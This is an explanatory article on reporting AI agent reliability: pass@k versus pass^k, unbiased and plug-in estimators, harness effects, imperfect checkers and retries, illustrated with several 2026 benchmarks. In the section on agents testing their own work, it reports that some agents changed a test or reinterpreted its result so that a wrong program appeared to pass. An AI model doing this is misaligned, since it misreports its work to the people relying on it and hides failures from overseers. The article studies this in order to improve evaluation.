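# How to report the reliability of AI agents: repeated attempts, harnesses, elapsed time and cost

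## What does a single pass rate measure, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and take several steps towards a goal. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order, check it against the policy, issue the credit and email the customer. People now use agents for errands, office work and fixing code. They usually judge whether an agent can do such work by its pass rate, the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that it completes.

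The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory, limits and any automatic retries. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. A task is one piece of work with defined inputs and a definition of success, and an attempt is one complete run at the task from a fresh start. The checker determines whether the attempt succeeded, and it can be a software test, a rule, a second model or a person. A good checker looks at the result and ignores the agent's own account of it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

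Suppose an evaluation has n tasks and makes m attempts at each, and the agent succeeds c₁ times on the first task, c₂ times on the second, and so on. Then

pass rate = (c₁/m + c₂/m + … + cₙ/m) / n

Papers often report the pass rate as pass@1. An agent that succeeds on nine of ten attempts at one task and five of ten at another has a pass rate of 70% over the two, though its rate is 70% on neither. Many evaluations set m, the number of attempts per task, to 1, so each task contributes a one or a zero. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a paper on agents that fix software bugs, ran each configuration once per bug in its main experiment and acknowledges that any given bug may count as fixed or unfixed by chance. Part of the experiment was rerun to see how much the results changed.

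### ShellBench: 53,100 runs of everyday errands

Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) went further in *ShellBench* and repeated every attempt. It covers 100 everyday tasks that people might give a personal assistant, such as arranging an appointment, checking a bill or planning a trip. They began with about 10.5 million requests that users of such assistants had agreed to share, grouped similar ones by computer, and had developers build tasks around the common kinds. Each task puts the agent in a simulated workspace of emails, calendar exports, receipts and saved web pages. The median workspace holds 188 files, and some are out of date or contradict each other. Four people other than the author reviewed each task.

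The study tested twelve models in five harnesses (OpenClaw, Pi, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code). Each pairing attempted 100 tasks three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation a model uses to think before it acts. The standard version of Hermes could not run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under the study's conditions, which left 59 pairings and a total of 53,100 runs (59 pairings × 100 tasks × 3 effort levels × 3 attempts), all made between 7 and 20 November 2026. The lead author works at the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the harnesses tested.

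Code tests grade ten of the tasks. A model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades the other ninety by opening the files the agent created or changed and working through a list of five to thirteen true-or-false criteria. Some criteria concern correctness, and others concern safety, meaning whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step such as disclosing a private calendar entry. An attempt fails if it fails any criterion or if the model judges any criterion too ambiguous to settle.

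One task shows how much it matters that an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. The user wants a restaurant for four people that evening and a note of the exact files behind the budget and timing decision. An old saved page lists one candidate as open, but the restaurant has emailed to say it is privately hired. Another has a table free, but at the wrong branch, and two of the diners have allergies. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. The largest group, 331 attempts, met every criterion except the one about naming the files. These are real failures, because the request asked for the file names, but a reader who saw only the 28.6% pass rate would probably guess that agents are bad at choosing restaurants.

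The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also adds some noise to the pass rate. Because it is one of the twelve models being tested, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the human graders on 89.9% of the 278 decisions for which they produced a reference answer. Each of these decisions covered a single criterion. Nobody measured agreement on whole tasks, where one wrong verdict can be enough to change the grade. When the team ran 40 unchanged submissions through the judge repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

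### Why the same agent passes and then fails

Most of the variation between attempts comes from the agent and its surroundings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens.

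*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a clarifying question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). Dividing each score by the temperature, taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of the four exponentials gives the probabilities. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates with 0.202, asks with 0.142 and denies with 0.019, so two separate runs make the same first move only about 47% of the time (the sum of the four squared probabilities). The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at 2.0. The numbers are invented, but the sampling mechanism is real. A different token might change the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can mean a different tool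 call, which returns different information that every later step depends on.

Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the software always takes the top-scoring token, the output can vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, changes the order of the additions. The same request sent twice can therefore produce slightly different token scores.

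A difference in the last digit is usually harmless. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that it can swap the two best tokens when they are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities across several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. Engineers who run their own servers can remove much of this numerical noise by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but customers of a hosted service usually can't.

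*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one such swap through two runs of the same agent at temperature zero. The task was to add a method to the Django web framework. The runs produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens and differed at the 94th. One run then searched for the relevant code only in a file it assumed contained it, while the other searched the whole directory. The first run inserted the method in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

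That pair came from a much larger experiment, which ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on each of 500 software repairs, for 60,000 attempts in all. For one of the agents, two runs typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero, so lowering the temperature delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it. It also reduced that agent's pass rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, although another model scored about the same at both settings. Many newer reasoning models don't offer a temperature control.

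Conditions outside the model also change between attempts. Web pages are edited, database rows change, services time out, and time passes. Hydari and Iqbal add the harness as a source of variation, since a search of stored notes may return different passages, or a timeout may trigger a fallback. An evaluator can't prevent these changes through model settings but can give every attempt a frozen copy of the environment, though the test will then have less variety than the real job.

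These changes are easy to miss in the overall pass rate. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. That experiment used open-weight models well behind the current leaders, but results were similar on ShellBench, which includes the leaders. In its median pairing, the pass rate over 100 tasks had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across the three attempts. These differences are modest partly because a task that flips from pass to fail cancels one that flips the other way, so two runs can both score 60% while passing rather different sets of tasks.

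### Can it ever do this, and will it do this every time?

Whether that matters depends on why someone is testing the agent. Suppose a laboratory wants to know if its agent could break into a company's network unaided. One success in twenty attempts is a 5% pass rate, which would be very poor on an ordinary benchmark. But for a dangerous ability, even one genuine success is cause for concern, because it shows that the agent can do the task, and an attacker who can fail unnoticed will run it again.

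Delegating a task to an agent means using the result with little or no checking of each step. A firm that lets an agent pay its invoices therefore needs to know that the agent will pay each invoice correctly, not just that it can pay one. Anthropic similarly distinguishes tests of whether an agent can do a task at all from tests of whether it can still do the task reliably. How strict the reliability tests must be depends on whether a person reviews the output. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation. A companion essay, *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan), contrasts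 a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name with an agent that runs an industrial plant.

A single pass rate doesn't show how often an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts at a task, or how often it succeeds every time. Suppose two agents both score 60% on 100 tasks. Agent A completes the same 60 tasks every time and never completes the other 40, while Agent B has a 60% chance on every task, independently on each attempt. With three attempts per task, Agent A succeeds at least once on 60 tasks, and Agent B on about 94 (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). Agent A succeeds all three times on 60 tasks, and Agent B on about 22 (0.6³ = 0.216). Someone testing for dangerous abilities should therefore be far more worried by Agent B. Someone with work to delegate should much prefer Agent A, because they can find out which 60 tasks it handles and keep the other 40 for people. Pass@k,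 which measures success at least once in k attempts, and pass^k, which measures success on all k, distinguish the two agents, but both require repeated attempts at the same task.

A very high pass rate leaves little room for hidden inconsistency. If an agent's true pass rate is 99% and its attempts are independent, its rate of three successes in a row must lie between 97% and 99%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a single accuracy figure from a single run reveals nothing about whether the agent would succeed on the same task tomorrow. Their objection is strongest for pass rates in the middle of the scale, where ShellBench's results are. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts, and the weakest passed 18.8%.

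Astra's 62.5% is an average over 4,500 runs, so chance in any single run hardly affects it. But readers can't tell from it which tasks the agent failed, or whether it failed the same ones again on the next attempt. They also can't tell how many tries the harness allowed before the checker evaluated the result, or how the model did in each of the five harnesses included in the average. The rate doesn't measure how long the user would have waited or how much the runs cost, including the money spent on failed attempts. It also counts every failure equally, so a dinner note that leaves out a file name lowers the rate as much as one that sends four people to a closed restaurant.

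## How often does an agent succeed every time rather than once?

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of how its other attempts went. It succeeds on all k of k attempts with probability p × p × … × p, or pᵏ. It fails all k times with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On a benchmark with many tasks, evaluators work out these chances for each task and then average them:

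pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

Some papers print pass^3 as Pass³. Pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary pass rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

Pass@k, the older measure, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), Milletarì and Kundu credit the standard estimator of pass@k to Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a program-writing model called Codex. (The Codex harness in ShellBench is a later product with the same name.) The measure made sense for writing programs because a programmer can run many candidates against a set of tests and keep one that works.

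Pass^k comes from τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents. These agents need to succeed on every attempt, because a shop can't issue five refunds and keep the correct one. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing agents on simulated users, uses pass^k to guard against the common mistake of declaring an agent ready after one successful run.

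### Why raising the pass rate to the power k misleads

Raising an agent's pass rate to the power k gives a correct estimate of pass^k only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent gets a hard task 75% of the time and an easy one 25% of the time, with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Its overall pass rate is 35%. Cubing that rate gives a pass^3 of 4.3%, but the true figure is 0.75 × 0.2³ + 0.25 × 0.8³, or 13.4%, nearly all of it from the easy task. Using the overall pass rate to calculate pass@3 gives an overestimate, 72.5% instead of 61.4%.

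For a pass rate P, pass^k lies between Pᵏ and P, and pass@k lies between P and 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. Any error from using Pᵏ for pass^k is therefore an underestimate, and any error from using 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ for pass@k is an overestimate. Agents A and B from the previous section, which both score 60%, are at opposite ends of these ranges. Agent A always completes the same tasks, so its pass^k and pass@k both equal P. Every task is equally hard for Agent B, so its pass^k is Pᵏ and its pass@k is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

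ShellBench's results fall between these extremes. With equally hard tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 62.5% would mean that it passed all three attempts in 24.4% of the sets of three that Koc and colleagues ran (one task, one harness, one effort level) and at least one in 94.7%. The actual figures were 48.8% and 75.1%. Together with the pass rate, they also determine how often Astra passed exactly one or two attempts:

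| Successes in three attempts | If every task were equally hard | GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 43.9% | about 14.8% |
| 1 | 26.4% | about 11.5% |
| 0 | 5.3% | 24.9% |

Astra got the same result on all three attempts in about 74% of sets, compared with the 30% expected if all errands were equally hard. The main reason is that some errands are easy for it and others are nearly impossible. The harness and effort setting also differ between sets, but they matter less. Astra's pass rate ranged from 55.4% to 65.3% across harnesses and from 60.1% to 64.3% across effort levels. Some sets probably had mixed results because the judge sometimes changes its verdict on identical work.

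The result of a first attempt therefore helps predict the result of the next. The table implies that after completing an errand once, Astra will complete it on the next attempt about 86% of the time, compared with about 23% after failing once. Based on the pass rate alone, the estimate would be 62.5% in both cases.

Raising the average success rate to a power gives the chance that an agent succeeds at several randomly chosen tasks, trying each once. If a user picks three errands at random and gives Astra each of them once, the chance that all three succeed is 0.625³, or 24.4%. If the user picks one errand at random and gives it to Astra three times, the chance that all three attempts succeed is 48.8%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how likely a day's varied work is to go through without a mistake.

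Most of the other models on ShellBench were less consistent than Astra. The average pass rate across all 59 pairings of model and harness was 44.4%, with an average pass@3 of 61.2% and an average pass^3 of 28.2%.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators observe only c successes in n attempts, not p itself. Koc and colleagues had n = 3 and k = 3, so they could count the sets with three passes and the sets with at least one. When n is larger than k, the standard method is to take every possible group of k attempts and calculate the share in which all k pass, or the share in which at least one does.

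Suppose an agent passes attempts 1, 2 and 3 at a task and fails attempts 4 and 5. There are ten ways to pick two attempts out of five. Three of the pairs contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30%. Only one pair contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. In general,

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n. Evaluators apply the formula to each task and average the results. Both estimators are unbiased, which means that if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times, the estimates would average out to the true value.

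Some researchers use a simpler plug-in estimator for pass^k, which treats the observed success rate c/n as if it were p and gives (c/n)ᵏ. The result can be much higher than the unbiased estimate. For an agent with 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 8, the unbiased estimate is C(8, 8)/C(10, 8) = 1/45, or 2.2%, while the plug-in estimate is 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

At first sight the plug-in figure looks like the sensible one, since an agent whose true success rate is 80% really does have a 16.8% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. But the evaluator doesn't know that the true rate is 80%, and an agent with that rate will often get nine or ten successes by luck. The table shows what would happen if an evaluator tested such an agent over and over, with ten attempts each time:

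| Successes in 10 | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Plug-in estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20.0% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 6 or fewer | 12.1% | 0% | 1.7% or less |
| Average over all tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimates average 16.8%, which is the true value, while the plug-in estimates average 28.7%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the plug-in method is biased because it in effect draws k attempts with replacement, so it can count the same success several times.

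The unbiased estimator is a poor guide to any single task because its estimates vary widely. For example, it gives an agent that passes seven attempts in ten a zero, the same as one that never passes. Over hundreds of tasks, this variation largely averages out, but the plug-in estimator's upward bias does not.

The unbiased estimator also needs at least k attempts per task. The plug-in formula can produce a "pass^20" from five attempts per task, but that figure is an extrapolation, because the agent never attempted any task more than five times. A pass^k figure is hard to interpret unless the report gives k, the number of attempts n and the estimator.

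### Thinkingbox: 507 support requests, twenty attempts each

Three attempts per task can't distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that almost never fails. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox-Bench, with 20 attempts at each of its 507 support requests, or 10,140 attempts per model. The requests are set at five fictional businesses: an online shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consultancy.

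In each attempt the agent talks to a customer or employee, played by another model (GPT-5.4-mini), and uses tools to read and change the company's records. The opening message is the same every time but often leaves out facts the agent needs, which the simulated user provides only if asked. The agent must also follow a company policy, for example by checking that an employee has the right approvals before granting access to a system.

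When the conversation ends, software compares the company's database with the one correct final state. An attempt fails if, for example, a refund is missing, a date is wrong or a support ticket is duplicated. Thirty tasks also have a check on the final message. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, so earlier attempts can't affect it.

The six models with the highest pass rates did as follows:

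| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
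| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a percentage point of each other on pass@1, but Astra is much more consistent. Astra either passed all twenty attempts or failed all twenty on 378 of the 507 tasks (75%), compared with 99 tasks (20%) for Kimi-K3. Astra succeeded every time on more than three times as many tasks as Kimi-K3, while Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on many more tasks than Astra. Their similar pass rates therefore don't mean that a company could swap one for the other.

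Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 but second on pass^20. Its pass@1 rank is fairly uncertain because the models ranked third to sixth have similar scores. On pass^20, its lead over the third-ranked model is much larger than the uncertainty in either score.

Astra's consistency includes failing 147 of the 507 tasks on all twenty attempts. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 at least once, so at least 116 of the tasks Astra never passed aren't broken or impossible.

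The published pass^20 figures can be higher than the share of tasks a model passed all twenty times. Li and colleagues say they use the plug-in estimator because the unbiased one gives zero for every task with fewer than twenty successes, and so can't distinguish between models on hard tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 68 of the 507 tasks all twenty times, or 13.4%, but its published pass^20 is 17.60%. A task it passed nineteen times adds nothing to the 13.4%, while the plug-in estimator counts it as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 of a task.

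However, Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507. A plug-in estimate would match that only if Opus 5 came close to twenty successes on hardly any of the other tasks. That is unlikely, because it passed 160 tasks sometimes but not always. The column therefore probably mixes the two estimators. The plain counts avoid this problem and leave Opus 5 first and Astra second.

### Failures that the agent didn't cause

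At k = 20, even rare technical faults in the test can substantially lower an agent's score. Li and colleagues count connection errors and other technical faults as failed attempts. Of the 9,157 conversations they examined for a separate check, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in a technical error. If all attempts had that error rate, an agent that never made a mistake would still have a pass^20 of only about 87% (0.993²⁰).

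The simulated user can also cause failures, since a detail it invents could lead a competent agent to the wrong record. In a separate audit of 19,390 simulated-user messages, two AI judges flagged 6.3% for claims that neither the user's brief nor the conversation supported. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate is probably lower.

A buyer will also run into connection errors and confused customers, so there is a case for counting the failures they cause. But pass^20 then measures the reliability of the whole system, and a reader can't assume that the model caused every failure.

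The simulated user also makes the test easier in some ways. Its wording changes between attempts, but it is always cooperative and never changes its mind. Agarwal and colleagues gave simulated users different personalities and found one task that their agent completed every time with some personalities but only half the time with others. They ran just 19 conversations, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that twenty attempts with one patient customer may overstate how well an agent would do with twenty different customers.

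### What repeated attempts add to a comparison

Pass@k and pass^k can show what kind of improvement a developer has made. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, further on similar support tasks, none of them from the benchmark, and its pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions at larger k, the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training had therefore mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do sometimes, and had taught it few new ones.

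Coding agents' success rates show a similar drop when they must succeed three times rather than once. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 284 tasks that involve answering questions about a large program, writing tests for it or reorganising its code. Each agent attempted each task three times. GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness had the highest pass rate, 43.5%, but completed only 29.2% of tasks on all three attempts (pass^3). Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had a slightly lower pass rate, 41.9%, and also completed 29.2% of tasks on all three attempts.

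Some other agents differed more in consistency than in pass rate. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 by about 3 percentage points on a single attempt (34.9% against 31.6%) and by more than 8 on pass^3, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts (22.9% against 14.4%). The opposite happened when Raghavendra and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in a minimal harness instead of Codex. Its pass rate fell by 5.5 points but its pass^3 fell by only 0.3, so Codex had hardly increased the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed every time.

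On ShellBench, Muse Wonder Full scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on pass@1 (47.4% to 47.0%), while Opus 5.5 led on pass^3 (29.4% to 26.0%). With only 100 tasks, both gaps are too small to show which model is better. Claude Fable 5.2 had similar pass rates in Hermes and Claude Code (65.3% and 63.0%), but its pass^3 was 53.0% in Hermes and 44.7% in Claude Code. A user who wanted the same errand done every week would therefore have more reason to care about the harness than the pass rates suggest.

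### How large should k be?

A larger k makes the test stricter, and a large enough k will make almost any agent look bad. The table shows how much a single task contributes to pass^k, depending on how often the agent really succeeds at it:

| True success rate on the task | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
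| 99% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent never fails. A task with a 90% success rate contributes about 0.73 to the average at k = 3, but only 0.12 at k = 20. At k = 100, even a task with a 99% success rate contributes only about 0.37. Pass^3 is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent is dependable enough to work unsupervised, while pass^100 is close to zero for success rates of both 95% and 50%.

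The right k depends on how often someone will repeat the task and whether one failure would undermine the other successes. Someone who wants an agent to plan one trip needs pass@1 and can ignore a poor pass^20. Milletarì and Kundu regard single-attempt success as a central measure because users want a task done without having to ask again. A company that has an agent prepare a weekly report, and would have to redo the quarter's accounts if any of the 13 reports were wrong, should look at pass^13.

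Even then, pass^13 would be an approximation. A benchmark repeats a task with the same files and records, but each week's report will have different numbers, and some weeks will be harder than others. The chance of thirteen good reports is therefore probably lower than pass^13 for a typical week. If the weeks had no more in common than tasks drawn at random from the benchmark, that chance would fall to the pass rate raised to the thirteenth power. The provider may also change the model during the quarter, but Milletarì and Kundu's formulas assume that the agent stays the same.

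If evaluators publish the number of successes and attempts for every task, readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts, with whichever estimator they prefer. Evaluators then don't have to guess which k their readers need.

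## When should a success after retries count?

Pass@k credits an agent with a task if any of its k attempts succeeds, but the user needs a single result. If an agent drafts ten versions of a contract and only one is sound, someone or something still has to find it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) splits this problem into coverage, which is another name for pass@k, and precision, which is how often a checker can pick a correct attempt out of the collection. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows a retry is needed unless a checker catches the failure. A success after retries is therefore usable only if the user has a checker that can find it.

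### When the checker is always right

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software verifies every step, so a wrong proof doesn't get through. A proof that Lean accepts on the hundredth attempt is as good as one it accepts on the first, so pass@k is the success rate the user gets. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that it does little harm if such a checker sometimes rejects correct work, because the agent can try again.

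Brown and colleagues also used programs' own tests as an automatic checker. They ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bug reports. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best agent at the time fixed 43% in one attempt.

However, the same tests were used to select and score the repairs, so a wrong repair that passed them counted as correct. A developer with a new bug also rarely has a finished set of tests for the repair. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on what that developer would get.

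### When the checker sometimes accepts a failure

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability p on each attempt. The checker accepts every correct attempt, but it also accepts a share f of the failures. The agent retries until the checker accepts something. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, with probability p.
- The attempt is wrong and the checker accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)f.
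- The attempt is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f), and the agent tries again.

Only an acceptance ends the process, and every new attempt has the same chances as the last. An acceptance on the hundredth attempt is therefore exactly as trustworthy as one on the first. In either case the accepted result is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Take p = 0.3 and f = 0.1. Each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct result that the checker accepts and a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts. The accepted result is correct with probability 0.3/0.37, or about 81%. The table shows what happens as the agent gets more attempts:

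| Attempts allowed | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.0% | 63.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 14.2% | 25.0% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 18.7% | 1.0% | 97.2% |
| No limit | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% | 100% |

Retries help a great deal here, but they also raise the user's chance of getting a wrong result that looks finished, from 7% to almost 19%. Getting beyond 81% requires a better checker or a better agent. Halving f to 0.05 would raise the figure to 90%. Wrong rejections also matter once f is above zero. If the checker in the example rejected half of all correct attempts, only 68% of accepted results would be correct (0.15/0.22).

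The formula applies to one task at a time. Over a mixture of tasks, the share of accepted results that are correct falls as the agent makes more attempts. Suppose half the tasks are easy (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.05), with f still at 0.1. Of the results that the checker accepts on the first attempt, 90% are correct. With unlimited retries, the share falls to 67%, because the agent soon finishes the easy tasks and keeps retrying the hard ones until the checker accepts a result, right or wrong.

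Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers had since written much more thorough ones. The team used the original tests as the checker and the thorough ones to find out which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the checker. Many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

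They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that the checker accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they counted no cost for running the attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. The result varied between model families, and at low penalties some families gained from many more attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

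There is a best number of attempts, such as five, only because the tasks differ in difficulty. On a single task, every accepted result has the same expected value, so retrying is either always worthwhile or never. In the example with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, it is never worthwhile if the harm from a wrong result is more than about 4.3 times the value of a correct one (0.3/0.07).

### Choosing by vote

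When there is no direct way to check an attempt, an evaluator can run many attempts and take the most common answer. This voting works for answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, but is little use for choosing among ten reports. It also fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If an agent gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

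Brown and colleagues tried this on maths problems with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. They selected final answers by voting or with a second model that scored each one. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. So for more than half of the problems, the 10,000 attempts included a right answer that the selection method did not choose.

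### Agents that test their own work

Coding agents often check their own work by writing and running tests before they submit it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined how well this works on 17 tasks that involve programming simulations of how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Claude Opus 5, in a simple harness that let it run and revise its code, had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. A user would get a correct program 96.5% of the time only with a checker that could pick out a correct one from three attempts, and the agents' own tests often failed to do this.

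Across six models and two harnesses, agents submitted 249 programs that failed the independent evaluation. Hamdi and colleagues used AI judges to review the records of these attempts. The judges found that in 73.1% of them, the agent's tests left out important conditions. In 12.0%, the agent had changed a test or reinterpreted its result to fit the program's output.

In 28.5% of cases, the tests and the program shared an error. Kimi K3, for example, used the wrong meaning of a material parameter both in its program and in calculating the results its tests should expect. For this kind of mistake, f is close to 1, and the agent doesn't retry because no test fails.

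The team also had a second model do the testing. This second model wrote its tests from the task description without seeing the source code, and only it could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, pass@3 was 97.6% and pass^3 was 88.8%, the best of any set-up in the study. The tester still approved wrong programs in 6 of 85 attempts, and in 10 of 85 when the models swapped roles. All 170 attempts ended with an approved program, so every failure reached the user as a finished result.

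It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the separate tester. Hamdi and colleagues never ran Astra or Fable alone in a harness that let it run code, so the pair's advantage over each model's single-response score includes the benefit of running the program.

### A person who reviews each result

For much professional work, the only checker is a person, and people also accept some failures and disagree about others. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked three quality-control experts to judge how agents had behaved at 30 points in their work. All three experts agreed on only 21. In a separate comparison, AI judges agreed only moderately with the experts.

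A program and a person can also check solutions in sequence. The research organisation Epoch AI does this for a set of unsolved maths problems, which it gives to each model four times. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program checks each proposed solution, but the solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician confirms it.

If each attempt has a 0.3 probability of success, a reviewer who never makes a mistake reads 3.3 results on average for each one they can use. The agent has helped with the task, but the reviewer hasn't delegated it, so pass@k with a human reviewer is weak evidence of how well an agent works alone.

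### Failures that return on every retry

A retry helps only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding. On some tasks it has almost none, because the cause of the failure, such as a missing tool or an instruction that the model consistently misreads, is still there.

DMAIC-Bench contains many such tasks. Peng and colleagues tested 13 models on 97 tasks in which an agent analyses factory data, and some of the analyses are valid only if an earlier check passes. In one task, inspectors accept or reject circuit boards, and the agent must first establish whether their verdicts are reliable. The verdicts are unreliable even after the plant rewrites its inspection criteria, so the agent should stop and report the problem. All 13 models correctly calculated how poorly the verdicts matched the answer key, but then analysed the reject rates anyway.

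Each model attempted every task three times. On the 18 tasks that require a switch to a different analysis, eight of the 13 models failed all 432 of their combined attempts. On the 31 tasks where the agent should stop early, Astra succeeded on all three attempts at ten tasks and on none at the other 21. Its pass rate and its pass@3, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, were therefore both 32.3%. If the tasks had all been equally hard, the extra attempts would have raised its success rate to about 69%.

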